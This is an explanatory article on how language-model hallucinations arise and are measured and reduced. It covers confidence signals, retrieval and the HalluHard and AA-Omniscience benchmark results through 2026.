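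When the researchers activated the features for known answers, the model answered that Batkin played chess. This suggests how some ordinary hallucinations arise. A model may have seen a name often enough to recognise it without having learned the fact needed to answer the question. Familiarity then suppresses the refusal, and the model guesses. The experiment shows that these features influence whether the model answers, but it does not measure what share of the model's everyday errors they explain.

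### Using the signal to change the answer

The simplest way to use a confidence signal is to set a threshold. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* shows that rejecting questions with corrected confidence below 1 − *q* reduces the error rate among the remaining answers to about *q* or less. For an error rate of about 5% or less, the software would keep only answers with at least 95% confidence. A threshold needs no retraining, but it also discards every right answer that falls below it, such as model D's 250 right answers at 50% confidence.

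A less specific answer can sometimes avoid this loss. A model might be only 2% sure that someone's birthday is 30 September but 90% sure that it is in autumn. With a confidence threshold of 75%, "in autumn" is more useful than either the date or a refusal. Kalai and colleagues use the term "behavioural calibration" for giving the most useful answer that meets the required confidence, without necessarily stating that confidence as a number. Testers can check it by setting several thresholds and comparing how often the model is right and wrong at each.

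Confidence can also help choose between several answers to the same question. Suppose three attempts give June with 20% confidence each and two give October with 80% each. An ordinary vote selects June, but a vote weighted by confidence selects October by 1.6 to 0.6. Damani and colleagues found that weighted voting was more accurate than ordinary voting on average across seven sets of questions. Weighted voting can therefore correct wrong answers, but the provider has to pay for every extra attempt.

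Altering activations changes the model's behaviour more directly. When a name is familiar but the fact seems to be missing, software could strengthen the features that lead the model to decline. This takes little computation and leaves the weights unchanged. Strengthening those features on every question, however, would also make the model decline questions it could answer. Anthropic's Batkin experiment made the model hallucinate, so it doesn't show how many errors the reverse change would prevent.

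DoLa, the decoding method by Chuang and colleagues that Fu and colleagues tried on quantized models, compares two layers of the network. Its premise is that factual knowledge often has more influence in later layers, so it favours tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last one. In an invented example, a model has to name the capital of Australia:

| Token | Earlier layer | Last layer | Last divided by earlier |
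|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.9 |
| Canberra | 0.10 | 0.40 | 4.0 |

Ordinary decoding at temperature zero chooses Sydney, while DoLa chooses Canberra. DoLa considers only tokens to which the last layer assigns a fairly high probability, because otherwise a very unlikely token could be chosen after a tiny increase in its probability.

DoLa works without retraining the model or generating several answers, though it has to calculate token scores for earlier layers as well as the last. The gain can be small (1.33 points in one of Fu and colleagues' tests), and DoLa can't supply a fact that the model never learned.

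### New subjects

A threshold that works on one subject may fail on another. In Damani and colleagues' experiment, calibration error rose from 0.03 on HotpotQA to 0.21 on the other tests for the model trained with the Brier reward, from 0.07 to 0.24 for the second model that estimated confidence, and from 0.10 to 0.38 for the linear probe. The model trained with the Brier reward still had the lowest error on unfamiliar questions, but an average gap of 21 points is too large for a user to treat its stated confidence as accurate.

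The trained model's confidence levels were also inconsistent across its separate answers. If only one answer can be right, the confidence in all the different answers should add up to no more than 100%. The totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA but often higher on new subjects, as they would be if a model were 80% sure the answer was June and 70% sure it was October.

The trained model's ranking of answers by confidence transferred to the other tests better than its percentages did. Its AUROC was 0.69 on HotpotQA and 0.68 on the other tests, so its confidence still helped to separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer might therefore be able to keep the ranking and correct the percentages with a few labelled examples from the new subject. Token probabilities transferred less well, with the highest AUROC on HotpotQA, 0.72, but only 0.60 on the other tests.

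Semantic entropy doesn't need training on answers labelled right or wrong, so it avoids one cause of this problem. It still depends on a second model to recognise when two answers mean the same thing. If that model fails to recognise two names for the same drug, it will count matching answers as different.

### Errors the model is sure of

All these signals are weakest when a model has learned a falsehood thoroughly. Semantic entropy works best on arbitrary guesses, which change from one attempt to the next. Vipulanandan and colleagues distinguish these guesses from errors learned from widespread misconceptions, which can be as stable as facts. If a false claim appears in thousands of training documents and the correction in only a few, the model may repeat the claim every time, giving a semantic entropy of zero.

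Training data can mislead a model even when every sentence in it is true. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* includes a question about the last name of a guitarist and rock singer called Elvis, the son of an actor. GPT-4 chose Presley, but the right answer is Perkins, since Presley's father wasn't an actor. Far more text has been written about Presley, which probably makes a model more likely to choose his name after "Elvis".

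Calibration doesn't solve this problem, because it describes groups of answers and can't show which ones in a group are wrong.

Probes and confidence rewards are more likely to catch such errors because they learn from reference answers from outside the model. A probe might distinguish a common misconception from a fact by the activations each produces, provided that its training examples label the misconception as false. If the reference answers contain the same misconception, the probe will learn to classify it as true.

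## Web search and retrieval, tested on HalluHard

Retrieval gives a model text from outside its weights, which can help when the model never learned a fact or consistently repeats a misconception. Confidence signals can't supply the missing fact, and most don't detect the repeated misconception. Whether retrieval improves the answer depends on which text is retrieved and how the model uses it.

### Where the search happens

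In the simplest arrangement, an application searches for information and pastes what it finds into the prompt. Developers usually call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a name that Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) first used for a more ambitious system in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They connected a language model to 21 million passages from Wikipedia and trained it together with the component that turned each question into a search vector. Their system got 44.5% of Natural Questions right, compared with 34.5% for T5-11B, a much larger model that answered without retrieval.

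A developer can also train the model to search. In *WebGPT* (2021), Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI taught GPT-3 to use a text-only web browser by writing commands to search, open a page or save a quotation. They trained it first on recordings of people browsing and then on people's judgements of its answers. Chatbots with web search now work in much the same way, and usually choose when to search and what to search for. This training changes the weights, but it mainly teaches the model to look things up.

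Retrieval can also be built into the network itself. DeepMind's RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues described in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (2021), splits text into chunks of 64 tokens. For each chunk, it finds similar passages in a database of two trillion tokens, and extra attention layers let the network use those passages to predict what comes next. With 7.5 billion weights, RETRO predicted text about as well as GPT-3, which has more than 20 times as many. That comparison didn't measure how often either model states something false.

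In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues moved facts such as birth dates into a database and inserted database lookups into the pretraining text. The training loss ignored the returned values, so the model learned to look them up instead of memorizing them. The models performed about as well on standard benchmarks as significantly larger ones, and an engineer could correct a fact by editing the database. The model would still lack the right date if the database entry were missing or wrong.

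### How HalluHard checks a claim

In published comparisons of commercial models with and without web search, the models use search as a tool. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested two of these models with the tool switched on and off, on questions meant to be difficult even with search.

HalluHard has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. Of the legal questions, 200 come from an earlier Stanford study and a language model wrote the other 50 from past bar exams. GPT-5-mini wrote the research questions from the abstracts of papers published up to 2023. Half of those papers have more than 1,000 citations and half have between 5 and 30, so the questions on the less-cited half cover rare facts that models seldom learn.

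After each of the first two answers, another language model plays the user and asks a follow-up question, so every conversation contains three answers. Except in programming, each question comes with an instruction to cite a source wherever the answer relies on one. To limit the cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 opening questions from each of the three areas that require citations and checked five claims per answer, or up to 1,500 claims per area.

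The checking is itself a small research project:

1. A language model extracts a claim together with its citation.
2. A second model searches the web for evidence, up to five times, and picks a few pages or PDFs to read in full.
3. The software keeps the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words at most.
4. A judge, GPT-5-mini, determines whether the cited source exists as described and whether it supports the claim. If it can't tell, a model with its own web search takes over.

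Reading the full text matters because a correct citation can still accompany a false claim. In one example, a model correctly cites the paper that introduced SimpleQA but writes that the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge". According to the paper, the answers must not change over time.

HalluHard applies a strict standard. Under its instructions for legal claims, a citation fails if any stated detail, such as the year, is wrong, and a claim fails if the source supports only part of it. A true statement with the wrong page number would therefore fail, while a false statement would pass if the model had copied it accurately from a mistaken source. This makes what HalluHard measures closer to a faithfulness error than to a factual hallucination, although the model chooses the source it must be faithful to.

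Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks them for packages, imports and functions that don't exist. One example is calling Python's json.loads with an "ignore_comments" option, which the function doesn't have. A response fails if it contains even one such fabrication.

Fan and colleagues use "hallucination rate" for the percentage that fails, but the rate of the same name in AA-Omniscience has a different denominator, so "failure rate" is a safer name. The failure rate is also somewhat uncertain. On more than 120 claims from ten research answers, the judge agreed with two human annotators 97.0% of the time about whether the citation was correct and 87.9% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. Disagreement on 12% of claims is large compared with a failure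 rate of 30%, though mistakes in opposite directions would partly cancel out.

### The same models with and without search

| Area | GPT-5.2-thinking | With search | Claude Opus 4.5 | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5% | 35.6% | 44.8% | 33.0% |
| Research papers | 75.3% | 52.6% | 84.0% | 29.6% |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0% | 48.8% | 85.6% | 29.2% |
| Programming | 32.2% | 15.8% | 25.7% | 29.0% |
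| Average | 53.8% | 38.2% | 60.0% | 30.2% |

Search halved the average failure rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2-thinking. This average combines three per-claim rates with a per-response rate for programming. The results are similar without programming, with the average falling from 71% to 31% for Opus 4.5 and from 61% to 46% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

The rate rose slightly in two of the eight comparisons, by 2.1 points for GPT-5.2-thinking on law and by 3.3 points for Opus 4.5 on programming. Search brought no clear benefit in those two cases, but neither rise is good evidence that it does harm. The programming result compares 600 responses with search to 600 without, and a gap of that size could well be chance. On the legal questions without search, GPT-5.2's failure rate varied by far more than 2.1 points depending on how much reasoning it did before answering.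 It was 28.8% at the low setting, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high.

Elsewhere, search had a large effect compared with using a bigger model. Moving from GPT-5-nano, the smallest GPT-5 model, to the standard GPT-5 lowered the average failure rate about 13 points, from 85.1% to 71.8%. Adding search to Opus 4.5 lowered its rate by almost 30 points. Reasoning helped the GPT models but made little difference to DeepSeek's, where the failure rate was 76.8% for the reasoning version and 75.8% for the ordinary version.

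Using a newer model also helped. Without search, the average failure rate fell from 64.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 53.8% for GPT-5.2-thinking, which OpenAI released four months later. The rate was 61.9% for Gemini 3 Pro and 77.1% for GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai. But every model in the paper failed more often without search than GPT-5.2-thinking and Opus 4.5 did with it.

Search nearly solves the problem on easier questions. Fan and colleagues cite a score of 95.1% on SimpleQA for GPT-5-thinking with web search, and about 3% of SimpleQA's questions are thought to be faulty. For longer answers on well-documented subjects, the highest hallucination rate is 37.7% in OpenAI's *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)* and 5.7% in its *Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*, though the two charts cover different sets of models. One page is usually enough to answer a short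 question, but HalluHard's questions call for many detailed claims, often from specialized documents, and each claim needs its own support.

### How a search fails

A question about Adam Kalai's birthday can go wrong at several points even when the model has a search tool.

The model may not search at all. A rule such as "search when unsure" depends on the model's ability to detect its own ignorance, which is weakest for half-learned facts. Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about obscure real things, such as the dimensions of *Surface 6*, an artwork by Abir Karmakar, and invented ones, such as a mountain called Everbriar. Models were more likely to decline questions about invented artworks and papers, and to give false answers about obscure real ones. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* suggests that a model has seen traces of the real item and fills in the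 rest with likely details. A familiar name similarly suppressed Claude's refusal in Anthropic's experiment. The study tested whether models would decline and didn't measure skipped searches, but a model that answers from a faint memory would presumably skip some searches it needed.

If the model does search, it may find the wrong page, perhaps one about a different Adam Kalai. *SEALQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collects questions for which web search returns conflicting, noisy or unhelpful results. Its main set consists of questions that strong models without step-by-step reasoning, such as GPT-4.1, almost never answer correctly. Because the researchers chose these questions for their difficulty, the near-zero accuracy doesn't indicate how often ordinary searches fail, but it does show that a model with a search tool can still answer incorrectly when the first results disagree.

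A retrieved page may also look right but be false. In May 2024 Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, advised people to add glue to pizza sauce, apparently because of an old joke on Reddit. HalluHard's judge would pass such an answer if it cited the joke accurately, so the benchmark's failure rate is a poor measure of this kind of error. A developer can reduce the risk by ranking sources by reliability, provided the ranking is accurate.

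A model can misread a page that is relevant and true. Vectara's summarization test isolates the reading step, and Gemini 3 Pro failed it on about one article in seven. Reading is harder on the open web. Fan and colleagues note that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open directly from the links they found. A model may then have only an abstract or a search snippet, yet still write about the details of the experiment.

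Finally, the model may attach a real source to a claim that the source doesn't support. The finished answer doesn't show whether the model wrote the claim from memory and added the link afterwards, or read the page and went beyond it. The table divides the failures on research questions by whether the citation itself was correct. The middle column is the overall failure rate minus the rate of incorrect citations.

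| Model | Citation incorrect | Citation correct, claim not supported | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| With search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| With search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the incorrect citations for both models. For GPT-5.2-thinking, that accounts for almost the entire improvement. Nearly nine in ten of its remaining failures cite a real source, and a user who checks only whether the link works would miss those. Search may also have corrected some unsupported claims, with that gain hidden by other claims that went from an invented source to a real one that still doesn't support them.

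Opus 4.5 also halved the share of claims that had correct citations but were unsupported. This may be partly because Claude cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT more often cited research papers, which are harder to open and summarize. The lower rate may reflect more modest claims as well as better reading, and a specialist might still prefer the answer that tried to use the paper.

An error made at any of these steps can carry over into later answers. The model sees its earlier answers when it writes the next one, so a bad citation becomes part of the text it works from. In the research conversations, GPT-5.2 without search gave 166 incorrect references in its first answers and repeated 34 of them (about 20%) in later ones. The other models in that comparison repeated about 4% to 13% of theirs. Failure rates rose over the three turns in law, research and medicine but fell in programming,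 where the follow-up questions tended to become narrower.

### Products that already search

HalluHard tests models through developer APIs. The products people buy have their own document collections, search software and instructions, so they need separate tests.

Some legal publishers advertised research tools with retrieval as free of hallucinated citations. The best-known early test of these tools came from Stanford in 2024. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. The tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without retrieval. Retrieval from a professional legal database helped, but the advertising was wrong. HalluHard reuses many of these questions but grades separate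 claims instead of whole answers, so comparing the percentages doesn't show whether legal answers have improved since.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a larger test in 2025 by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, covered the consumer products ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 of the products' answers to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common weakness, with serious problems in 31% of answers, such as a missing source or one that didn't support the statement. Major accuracy problems, including invented details and outdated information, affected 20%.

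The 45% includes answers that lacked context or presented opinion as fact, so it is not a rate of false statements. Gemini raised the total. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, mainly because of its sourcing. The broadcasters are independent of the AI companies but have a stake in the results, since the assistants use their journalism and compete for their audience. The versions they tested are more than a year old, and at least some of the faults have probably been fixed. Professional readers who opened the sources found far more wrong with the citations than with the facts, and this result is harder to dismiss because HalluHard shows the same pattern.

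### Is the rate without search still useful?

Many users have chatbots that can search, so a closed-book test measures a situation they never face. Results with search are a better guide to how reliable those chatbots are. On HalluHard, Opus 4.5 did worse than GPT-5.2-thinking without search but better with it. A buyer who went by the closed-book ranking would have chosen the wrong model for research and medical questions.

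HalluHard's own judge looks up nearly every claim in an answer, which weakens the usual objection that this would cost too much. The ten answers used to evaluate the judge contained about 120 claims, or 12 per answer. At up to five searches per claim, one answer could need as many as 60 searches. The search fees for all ten answers were about 11 cents, and most of the remaining cost was for the language model that read the results. A provider could afford this for a legal memo, but a user who wants a reply within seconds would not wait for it. Even with these searches, the judge disagreed with people on about one content decision in eight.

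Some statements also appear on no web page. A function in a user's own program is not on the web, so a search for it finds nothing even when the function is real. Fan and colleagues stopped checking programming claims one at a time for this reason. A conclusion that combines three sources may not appear in any of them either.

In practice, a model with search will look up some of its claims and write others closed-book, without looking them up. As an invented example, suppose it looks up 80% of its claims and gets 5% of those wrong, but gets 40% of the others wrong. Its overall error rate is 12%, and two thirds of its errors are in claims it never looked up. Halving the closed-book error rate would lower the total to 8%, while looking up 90% of claims instead would lower it to 8.5%. Closed-book claims can therefore cause most of a system's errors even when it looks up most of its claims.

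The calculation also assumes that the model chooses at random which claims to look up. A model that identified its doubtful claims and searched for those first would do much better with the same number of searches, which is why Yona and colleagues argue that models with tools still need self-knowledge. Fan and colleagues also recommend combining web search for niche facts with better awareness of uncertainty. A closed-book test that rewards a model for declining to answer measures part of this skill, because the questions it should decline are largely the ones it should look up when search is available.

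## AA-Omniscience over one year

AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test of this kind, and Artificial Analysis has run it on new models since November 2025. In that time, the share of questions that Google's best-scoring model got wrong fell from about 40% to about 5%, mainly because the newer model declined to answer far more often. The most accurate models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, instead got many more questions right but still guessed at most of the rest.

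### Writing and grading the questions

The original 6,000 questions cover six fields: business; health; law; software engineering; the humanities and social sciences; and science, engineering and mathematics. Jackson and colleagues chose these fields partly because they account for 44% of US wages. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 took facts from official documentation and other recognised sources and turned them into questions that each have one short answer, such as a date, a name or a number.

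The program then revised or discarded many of its own questions. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the program narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It dropped a question about when someone last modified the Python 3.13 documentation, because that tests familiarity with a web page rather than Python. Jackson and colleagues also tried the questions on models from several developers and used the results to keep the set difficult.

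Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the models' replies. Jackson and colleagues chose it because it agreed with human graders more often than the three other models they tried, but they don't report how often it agreed.

Each model answers the whole set once. When Jackson and colleagues repeated the test ten times on a sample of models, the net score had a standard deviation below 0.005. This is presumably on a scale from −1 to 1, in which case it is less than half a point on the published scale.

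### A new set of questions in October 2026

Version 1.1 has only 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed questions that had become too easy, along with the 600 it had published for developers. It also added new questions and corrected some that were ambiguous or wrong. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader.

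Removing easy questions lowers scores even if the models stay the same. If a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right and the tester removes 300 of those 600, its accuracy drops from 60% to 43%. Artificial Analysis reports that most models scored lower on version 1.1 and attributes this to the new questions. Comparing a model tested before October 2026 with one tested after therefore mixes a change in the models with a change in the test.

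### Results from November 2025 to November 2026

The table shows some of the leading models at each date. The last column is the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly, whereas the hallucination rate leaves out the questions it got right. The sign ≈ marks values calculated from the published figures, which are rounded. The words in brackets are reasoning settings.

| Date | Version | Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong, of all questions |
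|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2025 | 1 | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 48% | 4.8 | ≈31% |
| Nov 2025 | 1 | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 81% | ≈−10 | ≈49% |
| Nov 2025 | 1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 54% | 88% | 13 | ≈40% |
| Mar 2026 | 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 50% | 33 | ≈22% |
| Apr 2026 | 1 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | ≈86% | 20 | ≈37% |
| Sep 2026 | 1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | ≈73% | 43 | ≈24% |
| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | ≈69% | 46 | ≈22% |
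| Nov 2026 | 1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | ≈59% | 11% | 54 | ≈5% |

The first two rows come from the paper and the announcement Jackson and colleagues published with it. For Gemini 3 Pro, The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gives the net score, and *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives the accuracy and the hallucination rate. The other rows come from the benchmark's results page as it stood on 4 March, 24 April, 16 September and 1 November 2026.

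On version 1, the best accuracy rose from 39% to 67% in ten months. More recent training data can explain only a little of this, because fewer than 2% of the original questions depend on information first published in 2025. The newer models recalled more of what was already available to the older ones.

### More knowledge or more declining?

Gemini 3 Pro answered 54% of the questions correctly. It gave wrong answers to 88% of the other 46%, or about 40.5% of all questions. The remaining 5% or 6% were abstentions and partially correct answers. Subtracting the wrong answers from the right ones gives a net score of 13.5, which is consistent with the reported 13.

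Gemini 4 Carbon's accuracy follows from its net score and hallucination rate. If *A* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate, the net score as a fraction is *A* − *h*(1 − *A*), so

*A* = (net score + *h*) / (1 + *h*) = (0.54 + 0.11) / 1.11 = 0.586

Carbon therefore got about 59% of the questions right. It gave wrong answers to 11% of the remaining 41%, or about 5% of all questions. Because the published figures are rounded, its accuracy could be from 57.9% to 59.2%.

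| | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 4 Carbon | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 54% | 59% | +5 |
| Wrong | 40% | 5% | −36 |
| Declined or partially correct | 6% | 37% | +31 |

The changes were calculated from unrounded figures. At face value, about an eighth of the fall in wrong answers came from more right answers, and nearly all the rest came from declining to answer more often.

Knowledge probably contributed more than that. Carbon was tested on the new questions, which most models find harder. If Gemini 3 Pro had got only 45% of those right and guessed as often as before, it would have been wrong on 48%, and additional right answers would explain almost a third of the improvement. A model that often declines to answer also skips some questions it would have got right, so its accuracy understates what it can recall. Declining would still be the main cause of the improvement.

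Models tested on the same version of AA-Omniscience give a cleaner comparison. On 4 March 2026, Jackson and colleagues' results page listed the accuracy and hallucination rate of more than 200 entries. The shares below can be calculated from these two rates.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partially correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.9% | 40.1% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.3% | 22.3% | 22.4% |
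| GLM-4.7 | 29.3% | 63.9% | 6.9% |
| GLM-5 | 26.9% | 24.9% | 48.3% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 24.9% | 68.4% | 6.7% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash, February 2026 | 20.2% | 38.6% | 41.2% |

In each pair, the later model got slightly fewer questions right but far fewer wrong. Per 100 questions, Z.ai's GLM-5 gave 2.4 fewer right answers and 39 fewer wrong ones than the earlier model. In the experiment by Jha and colleagues, Qwen lost about one right answer for each wrong one it avoided. The ratio is probably better on AA-Omniscience because its questions are hard and open-ended. A model that has never learned an obscure date has almost no chance of guessing it, whereas a random guess among four options is right a quarter of the time.

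These pairs suggest that developers can greatly reduce false answers without teaching a model more facts. They don't prove that post-training alone was responsible, since Google, Z.ai and Xiaomi (which makes MiMo) may also have changed other things. The updated MiMo-V2-Flash comes closest to a fair test because it kept the same name, and it also lost the most correct answers.

### When the rate and the wrong answers diverge

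OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the results page in April 2026. Jackson and colleagues reported an accuracy of 57% and a net score of 20 for it, which imply a hallucination rate of about 86%, slightly higher than GPT-5's 81%. This means it guessed wrong on a larger share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. But because it answered more questions correctly, it gave wrong answers to only about 37% of all questions, compared with 49% for GPT-5.

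The contrast is stronger for Anthropic's models. Between Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude Fable 5.1, the hallucination rate rose from 48% to about 73%, while the share of all questions answered wrongly fell from 31% to 24%. The number of correct answers almost doubled, so the hallucination rate alone gives a misleading picture of how Claude's reliability changed.

High hallucination rates in the press are also easy to misread. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a rate of 91% for that model. Since the model's accuracy was 54%, it answered about 42% of a set of difficult questions wrongly, not 91%.

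The lowest hallucination rate on Jackson and colleagues' September 2026 page was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with only a billion weights. Other models of about that size got between 4% and 7% of the questions right in March. If MiniCPM5-1B got 5% right, a 1% rate would mean that it answered about 1% of the questions wrong and declined nearly all the rest, so it would seldom mislead anyone but would also seldom help.

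Even between good models, the better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On version 1.1, Fable 5.1 got about 9 more questions right per 100 than Gemini 4 Carbon, but it also got about 17 more wrong. The table shows how these results compare under different penalties for wrong answers.

| Points lost for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
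| 0.5 | 57 | 56 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |

Jackson and colleagues have suggested that a future version could reduce the penalty to half a point. Carbon's clear lead over the other model would then almost disappear, even if its answers stayed the same.

Artificial Analysis also uses the results in its Intelligence Index, a general ranking of models. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate another 5%. If a model with Carbon's results guesses on a question it would otherwise decline, its index score rises on average only if the guess has at least a roughly 60% chance of being right. This is close to what Kalai and colleagues asked for, because it penalizes guessing in a ranking that covers much more than hallucination.

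### Model size and reasoning

Among models with published weights, Jackson and colleagues found a clear link between size and accuracy, but larger models didn't consistently have lower hallucination rates. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic rarely disclose the size of their models, so outsiders can't directly check whether the leading models follow the same pattern.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models show this within one family. The table uses the figures from 4 March 2026. Where the page lists two versions of a model, the table uses the one with reasoning on.

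| Weights (billions) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1% | 37% | 36% |
| 4 | 13% | 80% | 70% |
| 9 | 15% | 82% | 70% |
| 27 | 21% | 80% | 63% |
| 35 | 20% | 84% | 67% |
| 122 | 25% | 85% | 64% |
| 397 | 31% | 89% | 61% |

Accuracy rises with size, except that the 35-billion-weight model did no better than the 27-billion one, perhaps because it uses only about three billion of its weights for each token. The hallucination rate also tends to rise with size. The 397-billion model gave 18 more right answers per 100 questions than the 4-billion one, but only about 8 fewer wrong answers, because it also declined to answer less often.

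The smallest model had by far the lowest hallucination rate and the fewest wrong answers, but it got only about one question in 100 right. Small models vary widely in how much they guess. Google's Gemma 3 had a rate of 32% with 270 million weights and 99% with four billion. Training may sometimes matter more than size. Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B V2 had a rate of 61%, compared with 82% for the Qwen model of the same size, although it also got fewer questions right.

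Better chips can therefore make a more knowledgeable model affordable, but not a more cautious one.

Spending more computation on each answer has mixed effects too. When OpenAI's GPT-5.2 moved from medium reasoning to its highest setting, its right answers rose from 38% to 44%, and its wrong answers rose from 38% to 45%. Longer reasoning apparently led it to answer more often, whether or not it had found the fact. When Claude Opus 4.6 went from no reasoning to its highest setting, its right answers rose only from 45% to 46%, but its wrong answers fell from 42% to 33%. A serving provider can offer more reasoning, but the model's training seems to determine whether the model then declines more questions or guesses more.

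### Figures that conflict

The results page of 1 November 2026 lists hallucination rates of 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model. Press coverage has also reported a rate of 4.2% for Carbon, but that figure probably belongs to Argon, since it rounds to the 4% on the page. The calculations above use the 11% from the evaluator's own page, which is the better source.

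Despite its lower rate, Argon was not among the three models with the highest net scores, so its net score was at most 46. By the same formula, it answered at most about 49% of the questions correctly, roughly ten percentage points below Carbon.

The page of 4 March 2026 shows a hallucination rate of 0% for Claude 4.1 Opus and Claude 4 Opus. This looks like an error. Both models are missing from the lists of accuracy and hallucination rates behind the charts, and Claude 4.1 Opus had a rate of 48% at launch. A model that gives no wrong answers has a net score equal to its accuracy. With its original accuracy of 36%, Claude 4.1 Opus would have scored 36 and led the ranking, but the page lists Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 33.

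Smaller differences also appear for models that should not have changed. Between November and March, Grok 4's accuracy rose from 39% to 41.4%, GPT-5's from 39% to 40.7% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 54% to 55.9%. All three rose, and by more than the variation Jackson and colleagues found between repeated runs. Corrected questions or more lenient grading could explain the increases. A two-point difference between dates is therefore weak evidence that a newer model knows more.

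### Limits of the test

GPT-5 wrote the original questions, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that the wording may suit OpenAI's models. Version 1.1 also corrected some faulty reference answers. Such faults matter more as models improve. If 2% of the reference answers were wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would appear to hallucinate on 2% of the questions. An error of that size would matter little for a model with 40% wrong answers, but it could account for a large part of Carbon's 5%.

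The original grading instructions are also inconsistent. They accept 1.75 metres for a man whose height is 1.73, but reject "1.5" for a software version when the reference answer is "1.5.0". They count 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when it is 28 million. A reply that admits ignorance and then names two possible people counts as declining to answer, even if one name is right.

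Jackson and colleagues' choice of questions may exaggerate the early progress. They favoured questions that were difficult for existing models, and a model sometimes misses a question by bad luck. A later model of equal ability, which was not used to select the questions, would tend to do slightly better on them.

All the questions are in English, many of the sources are American or British, and every answer is short. The results therefore don't measure how many false claims a model would make in an essay or in another language. The overall score also doesn't show differences between subjects. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

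One company writes the questions, runs the tests and keeps most of the questions private, which prevents developers from training on them but also makes the results hard to check. Outsiders can test models on a published sample. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions of version 1.1 had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by an average of 0.2 points, so the sample is a good guide to the overall score. Jackson and colleagues warned that the original sample was too small to assess single subjects.

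This test begins by telling the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, which few people do when they start a conversation. A model may guess more often without this instruction, so Carbon's 5% could understate how often it would answer the same questions wrongly in an ordinary chat.

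## OpenAI's own error rates from o3 to GPT-6

OpenAI also tests its models on material closer to ordinary use, including conversations in which ChatGPT users had complained of a factual error. By its own figures, most of its new models since 2025 have made fewer errors than their predecessors, some by more than half. But o3, GPT-5.1 and an October 2026 version of GPT-6 Luna made more errors than the models before them. OpenAI has changed its tests over time, so its figures can't be combined into a single trend.

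### Why o3 did worse than o1

The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 16 April 2025) is the developer's report on the two models' abilities and risks. It covers SimpleQA and PersonQA, a set of questions about publicly available facts about people. The table's last column is the remainder after subtracting right and wrong answers, presumably mostly abstentions.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Remainder |
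|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| | o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| | o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47% | 44% | 9% |
| | o3 | 49% | 51% | 0% |
| | o4-mini | 20% | 79% | 1% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly because smaller models know less about the world. It suggested that o3 makes both more correct and more false claims because it makes more claims overall, but said the cause needed more research.

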